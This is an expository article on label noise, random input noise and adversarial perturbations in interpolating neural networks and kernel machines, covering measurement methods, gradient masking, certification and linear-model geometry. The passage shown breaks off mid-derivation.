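# Random noise and adversarial perturbations in neural networks and kernel machines that fit their training data exactly

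## Exact fitting, random noise and adversarial perturbations

Neural networks and kernel machines learn from examples to predict labels, such as the object in a photograph or the price of a house. Practitioners often train them until their output matches every label in the training data, including the wrong ones. Such an exact fit is called interpolation, and statisticians long considered it a warning sign. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, quotes a popular reference work's claim that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly, meaning that it will do badly on data outside its training set. Large models often generalize well anyway, and researchers still disagree about why. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the usual explanation, a built-in preference for simple models, is incomplete because no theorem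 links the simplicity of a single fitted model to its accuracy on new data.

A model can fit its training data exactly even when many of the labels are wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that ordinary image networks could reach zero training error on randomly drawn labels. Such a network is useless on new images because its training labels were unrelated to the images. If some of the labels are still correct, the model can make useful predictions. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) randomized 80% of the labels, fitted kernel machines to the resulting data, and still got test accuracy well above chance.

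Networks that fit their training data exactly can tolerate random noise in their inputs but fail under smaller adversarial perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained two small networks on MNIST handwritten digits until the networks made no errors on the training images. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to those images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and at 0.3 one network misclassified 5% of the images and the other 4.3%. But when the researchers searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter the answer, the networks misclassified every image, with average distortions of only 0.058 and 0.065.

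Those networks had learned from the ordinary MNIST labels, so deliberately added label noise cannot account for the failure. Such noise does seem to make networks more vulnerable to attack, however. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, report this effect in networks trained to zero error on partly random labels, even where their ordinary test accuracy is high. It is puzzling that models that cope with so much randomness in labels and inputs fail against a much smaller, deliberately chosen change. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask whether interpolation itself is part of the cause.

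### Training data, test inputs and the size of a change

A training set consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, and $y_i$ is its label. Test inputs are new draws from the same distribution as the training inputs. The label is one of finitely many classes in classification and a real number in regression. The usual regression model, which Peng and Yang adopt, is $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, where $f^*(x)$ is the average label at $x$ and $\xi$ is a random error.

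No classifier can be right every time if the same input sometimes comes with different labels. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class at each input, which gives it the lowest possible error for a given distribution, called the Bayes error. Nobody can compute this classifier for real data, since that would require knowing the distribution, but we can use it to define a wrong label as a training label that differs from the Bayes classifier's answer.

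Random relabelling leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged. Suppose an experimenter replaces each label, with probability $q<1$, by a uniform draw from the $k$ classes. Every class gains the same amount of probability from the random draws, so the most probable class at each input stays the same. What does change, as Belkin and colleagues note, is the error of the Bayes classifier when one scores it against the noisy labels. If that error was $e$ before, it becomes

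$$q\,\frac{k-1}{k}+(1-q)\,e.$$

With two classes, clean original labels and $q=0.8$, 40% of the labels are wrong rather than 80%, because half of the random draws land on the correct class. The best achievable error is therefore also 40%, against 50% for guessing. Sanyal and colleagues instead flip each label with probability $\eta$, so $\eta$ is itself the share of wrong labels. Comparing noise rates across papers requires checking which convention each paper follows.

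The size of a change to an input depends on the norm. For a change $v=(v_1,\dots,v_d)$ the two common choices are

$$\|v\|_2=\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v\|_\infty=\max_j |v_j|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, so a limit of $\epsilon$ allows an attacker to alter every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify using the $\ell_\infty$ norm by the way computers store images. Images stored with 8 bits per pixel lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that.

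The two norms can differ greatly for the same change. Altering all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.06 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.06 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.06\times\sqrt{784}=1.68$. Szegedy and colleagues report distortion as the $\ell_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, which puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of the noise.

### Interpolation and the kernel machine

Belkin and colleagues call a classifier *interpolated* if its square loss on the training data, the squared difference between output and label, is zero or close to zero, and *overfitted* if its classification error on that data is zero. An interpolated classifier therefore has zero classification error, but an overfitted classifier may not be interpolated. For example, if the labels are $-1$ and $+1$ and the model predicts by the sign of its output, an output of 0.2 where the label is $+1$ gives the correct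 class but leaves a squared error of 0.64.

Many classification networks meet only the weaker condition, zero classification error. Belkin points out that their standard training loss, cross-entropy, reaches zero only as the output grows to infinity. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly without its output equalling the label. It still returns the wrong class at every mislabelled training input, whatever its numerical output. The theorems on adversarial attacks by Sanyal and colleagues, and the stronger ones in Paleka and Sanyal's *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), require only zero classification error.

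For kernel machines one can write the interpolating model down. A kernel $K(x,z)$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i K(x_i,x).$$

Setting $f(x_j)=y_j$ at every training input gives $n$ linear equations in the $n$ weights. Collect the similarities between training inputs in a matrix $K$ with entries $K_{ij}=K(x_i,x_j)$, and the equations become $K\alpha=y$, with the solution

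$$\alpha=K^{-1}y.$$

The inverse exists if the kernel is positive definite, which guarantees that the matrix has only positive eigenvalues as long as no two training inputs coincide. Two standard kernels with this property are the Gaussian and the Laplacian:

$$K(x,z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(x,z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The Gaussian kernel is smooth everywhere, while the Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak where the two inputs are equal.

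Infinitely many other functions pass through the same training points. Each kernel defines a space of functions and a norm on it, which tends to be larger for functions that vary more sharply. The formula above gives the interpolating function with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolant. Its squared norm is $\alpha^\top K\alpha$.

In an example with two training inputs, each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. If both labels are $+1$, both weights are about 0.53 and the squared norm is about 1.05. If one label is $+1$ and the other $-1$, the weights are $10$ and $-10$ and the squared norm is 20. Fitting a wrong label close to a correct one thus takes large weights of opposite sign, which make the norm large. Ordinary training also produces the minimum-norm interpolant, because gradient descent on the square loss, which lowers the loss in small steps, converges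 to it when the weights start at zero.

As certain neural networks grow wider, their output becomes nearly linear in their weights near the random starting values. Belkin credits this discovery to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. A very wide network whose weights stay near those values behaves like a kernel machine with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,z)=\langle\nabla_w f(w;x),\nabla_w f(w;z)\rangle$. This kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output at each responds to small changes in the weights $w$.

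### Three meanings of "robust to noise"

**Label noise** changes some training labels at random before training. The choice of labels and their new values are independent of the inputs, which stay the same. The experimenter then trains a model on the corrupted set and measures how well it predicts on new inputs. The result describes a training procedure on a given kind of data, so one cannot measure tolerance of label noise on a network that has already been trained. Paleka and Sanyal distinguish random label noise from data poisoning, in which an adversary picks the training labels to change.

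**Random input noise** is added to a test input after training, when the model is fixed. The noise is drawn without using the model, from a distribution whose form and scale are set in advance. Szegedy and colleagues drew Gaussian noise with a set standard deviation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, drew a direction uniformly at random and measured how far the input must move along it before the predicted label changes.

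A model that tolerates moderate random noise may not tolerate other changes that happen without an attacker. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) groups noise with blur as "common corruptions", separate from adversarial attacks, and describes vision models as losing accuracy under both. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found them generally not robust. Brightening an image shifts all its pixels in the same direction, which independent noise almost never does.

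**Adversarial perturbation** also enters after training and also leaves the model fixed. The test input is still a random draw, but an attacker who knows the model and the input chooses the change, subject only to a limit on its size, the perturbation radius. Goodfellow and colleagues give a one-step recipe. Let $J$ be the training loss at input $x$ with its correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

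$$x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Random input noise and adversarial perturbations therefore both test the same trained function. Random noise shows how the function behaves at typical points near $x$, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst point near $x$. Formal measures of robustness accordingly use an average over nearby points for noise and a maximum for attacks.

### One wrong label on a line

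The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It fits its training data exactly, since the closest training input to $x_i$ is $x_i$ itself. It still predicts tolerably well on noisy data. Belkin recalls a classical result that its error is at most twice the Bayes error in the limit of infinite data.

In a simple example, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 100 and the correct label is blue everywhere. There are 100 training inputs, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5. All are labelled blue except the one at 20.5, which is mistakenly labelled red. The rule then predicts red between 20 and 21 and blue everywhere else.

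The label noise here is one wrong label in a hundred, at 20.5. If test inputs fall evenly along the line, the rule is wrong on 1% of them. Correcting the label and applying the rule again reduces the error to zero. The wrong label therefore adds one percentage point of error, and measuring this takes two runs of the training procedure.

Random noise now shifts each test input to the faulty classifier by an amount drawn uniformly between $-2$ and $2$. Without noise, the classifier labels an input at 19.2 blue. The noise moves this input into the red segment only if the shift is between 0.8 and 1.8, which happens one time in four. It never moves an input at 50 into the red segment. Over all test inputs, the error stays at exactly 1%, because on average the noise moves as many inputs out of the red segment as into it.

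An attacker with a perturbation radius of 2 can move the input at 19.2 to the right by slightly more than 0.8 and get the answer red every time. The attacker can get red from any input between 18 and 23, which is 5% of the line. For any radius $r$ up to 20, the attacker can cause an error on $(1+2r)\%$ of inputs, while random shifts of up to the same size leave the average error at 1%.

In one dimension the attacker's advantage over chance is modest, since a random shift of the input at 19.2 moved it into the red segment a quarter of the time. The MNIST networks, however, have 784 input dimensions, and noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 to the same images did.

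## How the two kinds of robustness are measured

### Error under label noise

Experimenters measure tolerance of label noise by training the same kind of model several times, randomizing a larger fraction of the training labels each time, and plotting the error on new inputs against that fraction. To study interpolation, they also need each model to fit its training labels exactly. They compare the curve with the Bayes error.

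The position of the line depends on the test labels. With clean test labels it is flat, since random relabelling leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged. If the experimenter corrupts the test labels as well, the line rises with the noise. Suppose there are two classes, clean original labels, and noise that makes 20% of labels wrong. A model that misclassifies 5% of test inputs by the clean labels disagrees with a fraction

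$$0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2=0.23$$

of the noisy labels, against 0.20 for the Bayes classifier. The same model is five percentage points above the line on clean labels and three points above it on noisy ones.

For datasets such as MNIST, where people agree on almost every label, one can assume the Bayes error is near zero before corruption and calculate the line from that value. In regression the corresponding measure is the standard risk, $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-f^*(X))^2]$. Experimenters can compute it directly only in simulations, where they choose $f^*$. Comparing the model's predictions with noisy labels instead of $f^*$ adds the variance of the label noise to the risk.

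### Error under random input noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both kinds of input robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every input that a classifier gets wrong. The error rate under random noise is the probability that a noisy input falls in this set. Adversarial robustness depends on the distance from a clean input to the nearest point of the set. For a classifier $h$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the error rate is

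$$\Pr\big[h(X+\delta)\neq Y\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Researchers estimate robustness to random noise by adding fresh noise to test inputs and counting the errors. Small details of the procedure can change the result a great deal. Ford and colleagues tested an image classifier on strong Gaussian noise and found it 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published copies of the noisy images, which were compressed JPEG files.

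Ford and colleagues instead fix the error rate and find, for each image, the noise level $\sigma$ at which the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. This distinguishes between images that would all show no errors at a low noise level.

The random-direction measure of Fawzi and colleagues gives a length instead of a rate. For a random vector $v$ of length 1, it is

$$\min\{|t| : h(x+tv)\neq h(x)\},$$

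the distance to the decision boundary along the line through $x$ in that direction. Their semi-random measure replaces the line with a random subspace of higher dimension, in which an attacker may search.

### Adversarial risk and the smallest perturbation

For regression, Peng and Yang measure the adversarial risk at perturbation radius $r$ by

$$R_r(f)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'\in B(X,r)}\big(f(X')-f^*(X)\big)^2,$$

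where $B(X,r)$ is the ball of all inputs within distance $r$ of $X$ and the supremum is, in effect, the largest value over that ball. At $r=0$ this is the standard risk. For classification one counts an input as an error if any point in the ball gets the wrong label:

$$\Pr\big[\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le r\text{ and }h(X+\delta)\neq Y\big].$$

A third quantity, which does not depend on a radius, is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. This is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, $\min\{\|\delta\|:h(x+\delta)\neq h(x)\}$. If the classifier is right at $x$, an attacker with radius $r$ succeeds when $r$ is at least this distance. The distances for all points in a test set therefore give the adversarial error at every radius.

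The average distance from the images to the decision boundary is much less informative than the individual distances. If every image is at distance 1, an attacker who can move each image by at most 0.5 never succeeds. If half of the images are at distance 0.1 and half at 1.9, the average is still 1, but the attacker succeeds on the half at 0.1.

### Comparing the sizes of perturbations

The squared $\ell_2$ norm of Gaussian noise is a sum of $d$ squared coordinates, each equal to $\sigma^2$ on average, so the norm is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d=3{,}072$. At $\sigma=0.1$, Ford and colleagues calculate a typical norm of about 5.54, and the norm varies by only about 0.07 from draw to draw. A customary $\ell_2$ attack radius for these images is 0.5, about one eleventh of that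 norm. For noise to have a typical norm of 0.5, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.009.

Noise and an attack with the same $\ell_\infty$ limit can differ in $\ell_2$ norm. With a limit of $\epsilon=8/255$ per CIFAR value, an attack that changes every value by the full amount has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. Noise drawn uniformly from the same range has an average squared coordinate of $\epsilon^2/3$, so its $\ell_2$ norm is about 1.00.

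If the noise always stays inside the attacker's ball, the attacker could choose any perturbation the noise might produce, so the error rate under the best attack is at least as high as the error rate under noise. This is not guaranteed for longer noise. For example, noise of length 5.5 may cause more errors than an attack of length 0.5.

Noise tolerance also depends heavily on the size of the noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, measures how often a model stays correct when noise is added to images that it classifies correctly without noise. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 97.64% when uniform noise changed each value by up to 0.03. It fell to 76.19% at 0.08 and 47.07% at 0.12, so any description of this network as robust to random noise needs to state the size of the noise.

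### What samples, attacks and certificates establish

If the error probability under noise is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to about 5% when $p=3/n$. An experimenter who sees no errors in 10,000 draws can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 0.03%. This bound applies to a single image if all the draws perturb that image, and to the average error probability over images if each draw uses a new test image.

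Neither bound gives information about the worst point. The errors may occupy a region too small for the draws to hit. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) notes that this region may even have probability zero.

Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of very rare errors with multi-level splitting. They score each perturbed input by the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right class, so an error occurs when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score kept becomes the cut-off. The method copies the kept perturbations until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the cut-off. It repeats these steps, raising the cut-off each time, until the cut-off reaches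 zero. The estimated error probability is the product of the fractions kept, so an error with probability $10^{-12}$ takes about twelve rounds.

A test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 specified properties had violations. Splitting found violations for all 172, whereas ten billion plain random draws per property found none for eight of them. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain random draws. Splitting cannot prove that no violations exist, because it stops once its estimate of their probability falls below a preset minimum.

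Attacks and certificates bound the adversarial error from opposite sides. An attack that finds a misclassified point within the radius proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failed attack proves nothing. A certificate is a proof that the ball around an input contains no misclassified point. Hence

$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\;\text{adversarial error}\;\le\;1-\text{certified accuracy}.$$

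For example, if an attack succeeds on 400 of 1,000 test images and a method certifies 450 others, the adversarial error lies between 40% and 55%, with 150 images undecided. The exact error is difficult to compute because, as Ford and colleagues point out, it requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test point, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

One way to certify an input is to compute a region that contains every output the network could produce for inputs in the ball. If the whole region corresponds to the correct class, the input is safe. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, because the region is larger than the true set of outputs. Webb and colleagues ran out of memory at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.2 and 0.3 when they applied a certificate of this type to a small MNIST network. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a modified classifier that takes a vote over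 noisy copies of the input.

### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust, because an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in many small steps that raise the loss and moves it back into the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained to reduce its loss on the most harmful of many random perturbations. Its accuracy was 41.79% under ten steps of PGD and 33.45% under twenty. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also uses gradients, reduced it to zero.

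PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, so it can fail to find nearby misclassified points when the gradient gives it no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, if a model first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays at its starting point. A larger change can still alter the rounded values and the model's prediction.

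Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identify three ways defences obfuscate gradients. A step like rounding can make the gradient nonexistent or wrong. Randomness inside the model can make a gradient from one run misleading. Repeated passes through a network can make the gradient vanish or explode. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it.

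Several checks can expose the problem. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists three of them:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- An attack that uses the model's own gradients should beat one that transfers adversarial examples from another model.
- Accuracy should approach zero once the perturbation radius is large enough.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should raise the attacker's success rate. Passing such checks is not conclusive, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into a network and found a counterexample to the usual five-point checklist (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

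Standard attack suites reduce the risk by combining different methods. AutoAttack, the most widely used, runs several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. A fixed suite may still miss a weakness specific to a new defence. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which researchers design with full knowledge of the defence.

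Testing a defence on random noise is another check that takes little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences whose apparent robustness other researchers had already traced to masked gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But they also found an adversarially trained MNIST network that had become more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise, so a lack of improvement under noise is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that it fails.

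### Measures between the average and the worst case

An average can hide a small region of very high loss, while a maximum ignores how small that region is. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with one formula. For a loss $\ell$ and random perturbations $\delta$, they compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

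At $q=1$ the formula gives the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose the loss is 10 on one perturbation in 10,000 and 0.1 on all the others. The formula then gives about 0.10 at $q=1$, 4.0 at $q=10$ and 9.1 at $q=100$. A sample of 1,000 random perturbations would miss the high-loss perturbations about nine times out of ten, and the estimate would then be 0.1 for every $q$.

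Rice and colleagues avoid this by sampling high-loss perturbations more and more often as the calculation proceeds. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.03 per value, the average loss was 0.453. At $q=1{,}000$ their method gave 4.991, while 500 plain random draws gave 1.216. PGD found a loss of 18.142, so the estimate was still far below the worst case even at this very large $q$.

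*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as robust if the model correctly classifies at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of its random perturbations. The tolerance $\rho$ is easier to interpret than an exponent. For a standard CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 8/255, 86.35% of test images were robust by this definition at $\rho=0.1$ and 79.17% at $\rho=0.01$. Under PGD, an adversarial attack, the network classified 1.25% of test images correctly.

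Small tolerances require many draws per image. With 100 draws and a tolerance of $\rho=0.01$, an image whose true error probability is 3% would pass about one time in five.

Allowing even a tiny fraction $\rho$ of errors is very different from allowing none, as Robey and colleagues prove for two Gaussian classes and perturbations of bounded $\ell_2$ norm. They compare the lowest probabilistic error that a linear classifier can achieve with the Bayes error. The gap between the two shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows for any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, but it does not shrink when $\rho=0$.

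These measures assume the experimenter knows how the noise is distributed. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead search a permitted set of noise distributions for the one that causes the most errors. They prove that the resulting accuracy lies between adversarial accuracy and the accuracy under any one distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation at a given input, the measure equals adversarial accuracy.

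In practice they train a small network to generate harmful noise, but this search can miss the worst noise, just as an attack can miss the worst perturbation. By their theorem, the worst noise that may depend on the image should do at least as much damage as the worst noise that may not. Yet in a test on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255, accuracy was 84.17% under image-dependent noise and 73.25% under independent noise. The search had therefore not found the worst image-dependent distribution, and the higher figure overstates the model's robustness.

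### Which answer counts as correct

All these measures compare the model's output at the perturbed input with a reference answer. Ford and colleagues assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, and Peng and Yang's adversarial risk likewise uses the true value at the original input. This is reasonable for small changes to an image, but it can assign a positive error to a perfect model. If $f^*(x)=2x$ and the model equals $f^*$, an attacker who can shift the input by up to 0.1 can change the output by 0.2, so the adversarial risk is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The risk would be zero if the true value were taken at the perturbed input, as Peng and Yang do in one step of a proof.

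The assumption also fails in classification when perturbations are large. If every pixel can change by its full range, the ball contains every possible image, and a classifier should not give them all the same label.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) measures adversarial risk by comparing the model's output at the perturbed input with the noisy label $Y$ instead of the true value. This risk can never fall below the variance of the label noise, even for a perfect model and a perturbation radius of zero. Any comparison with the risk of Peng and Yang has to account for this difference.

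Other measures compare the model's predictions with its prediction on the original input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes one, the probability that noise changes the prediction. This measures stability rather than accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable. If the test includes only images that the model classifies correctly, the difference disappears, because the model's prediction on each original image is the correct label.

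That restriction changes the denominator, however. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified images for noise but by the number of all test images for attacks. This is why their standard network can score 97.64% under noise when its accuracy without noise is only 94.85%. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 92.6% of all test images, which can be compared with the network's 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

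### Reporting both kinds for one model

A protocol for testing how interpolation affects both kinds of robustness could run as follows:

1. Train the model at several levels of label noise, confirm that it fits every training label, and report its error on clean test labels at each level.
2. Add random noise to the same test inputs. Report the distribution, the typical norm and the number of draws, and include noise that stays within the attacker's ball.
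3. Attack the same inputs at several radii with a standard suite and, if the model has an unusual design, with an adaptive attack. Check that accuracy falls to zero at large radii.
4. Certify as many inputs as the available computing power allows, and give the adversarial error as a range.
5. Divide every result by the same number of test inputs and use the same reference answer throughout.

Wang and colleagues' results for one CIFAR-10 network illustrate steps 2 and 3 at a single radius, with each input value changed by at most 16/255. The reported accuracies cover the images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. Multiplying them by the network's clean accuracy of 87.72% converts them to shares of all test images.

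| Perturbation | Accuracy on correctly classified images | Share of all test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.7% |
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 85.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 83.6% |
| Noise from a trained generator | 76.29% | 66.9% |
| PGD, three steps | 3.10% | 2.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.0% |

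## Why random input noise misses errors that an attacker finds

A linear predictor is the simplest model in which random noise and an adversarial perturbation of the same length have very different effects. Its output is $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, so adding a perturbation $\delta$ to any input changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. Only the component of $\delta$ along $w$ affects the output.

### Random and chosen changes to a linear predictor

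Suppose that $\delta$ has length $r$ and a uniformly random direction, so that $\delta=ru$ for a random vector $u$ of length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, which must be $1/d$. The product of two different coordinates averages zero, because flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution of $u$ unchanged. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big]=r^2\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb{E}[u_iu_j]=\frac{r^2\|w\|_2^2}{d}.$$

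An attacker instead chooses the direction of $\delta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $r\|w\|_2$, and it reaches this value when $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. The squared change is then $r^2\|w\|_2^2$, which is $d$ times the random average, so the change is $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square random change.

If a regression predictor is off by $a$ at $x$, random changes raise its expected squared error from $a^2$ to $a^2+r^2\|w\|_2^2/d$. An attacker can raise the squared error to $(|a|+r\|w\|_2)^2$ by pushing the output further in the direction of the existing error. With $d=784$, $a=0.5$ and $r=\|w\|_2=1$, the squared error goes from 0.25 to an expected 0.2513 under random changes and to 2.25 under attack.

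A linear classifier predicts by the sign of $f(x)$, so its decision boundary is the flat surface where $f(x)=0$. The distance from $x$ to this surface is $\Delta=|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, and an attacker needs a perturbation of only that length. Along a random unit vector $v$, the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/|w\cdot v|$. Since $|w\cdot v|$ is typically about $\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, this distance is of order $\sqrt d\,\Delta$. When $d$ is large, half of all directions require more than about $1.5\sqrt d\,\Delta$.

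Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a version of this result that allows a small error rate. For each input they take the largest radius at which random noise changes the predicted label with probability at most $p$. For any linear classifier and any $p$ below $1/12$, the average of this radius lies between

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-12p}}$$

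times the average distance to the decision boundary. At $p=1\%$ the limits are $0.31\sqrt d$ and $1.07\sqrt d$. In high dimensions the part of the noise along $w$ is close to Gaussian, and a direct calculation then gives about $0.43\sqrt d$.

They compared this with experiments on support vector machines, classifiers that seek a wide gap between the classes. One task was to tell the digit 4 from 5 in MNIST, and the other was to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1. The linear machine has a flat boundary, while the quadratic and cubic machines use polynomial kernels and have curved ones.

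| Task and classifier | Training error | Average attack distance | Average noise radius at 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 4.8% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Digits, cubic | 0% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Photographs, linear | 14.5% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 4.2% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Photographs, cubic | 4% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

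The calculated factor $0.43\sqrt d$ is 12 for the digits and 24 for the photographs. These values agree well with the ratios, which are approximate because the attack distances were rounded. The linear classifiers tolerated random noise with a norm nearly as large as the image's.

The gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations does not require interpolation. The derivation uses only the trained predictor's weights, and the linear machines show the full gap even though they misclassify 4.8% and 14.5% of their training images. Fitting wrong labels can create errors close to an input and so reduce $\Delta$, but for a flat boundary the factor $\sqrt d$ does not depend on $\Delta$.

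### How rarely noise crosses a nearby boundary

The same geometry gives the probability that noise causes an error. Noise of length $s$ in a random direction has a component of typical size $s/\sqrt d$ towards the boundary. It crosses a flat boundary at distance $\Delta$ with probability about $\Phi(-\sqrt d\,\Delta/s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that this probability falls exponentially with the dimension $d$.

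They also tested two trained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A gradient-based attack changed the label of 94% of the images for ResNet50 and 97% for VGG19. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack they had found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19.

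Noise succeeded more often on smaller images. In two-class problems from CIFAR-10, the same test changed the label for a median of 41% of the vulnerable test images, far more than a flat boundary would allow. With $d=3{,}072$ and noise ten times as long as the attack, the noise must deviate by 5.5 standard deviations to cross a flat boundary, so 2,000 draws would succeed on about three images in 100,000. Either the attack often missed a much smaller perturbation, or the boundary curves towards many of the images. The flat model explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but it does not predict how often noise succeeds on individual images.

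The gap also depends on how $\Delta$ compares with the length of the noise. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance to a flat boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a constant chance of causing an error. In the formula above, this happens when $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, because $\sqrt d\,\Delta$ then stays constant. Noise misses a classifier's errors when the boundary is close to the inputs, but not that close.

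### Attacks within a random subspace

Random noise and a full attack are the two ends of a range. Fawzi and colleagues studied the cases between them with their semi-random measure, which lets an attacker search a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. The attacker can move only along one random line when $m=1$ and can search the whole space when $m=d$.

For a linear classifier, the best direction within the subspace is the projection of $w$ onto it. A random $m$-dimensional subspace captures about a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the projection has length $\sqrt{m/d}\,\|w\|_2$. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length

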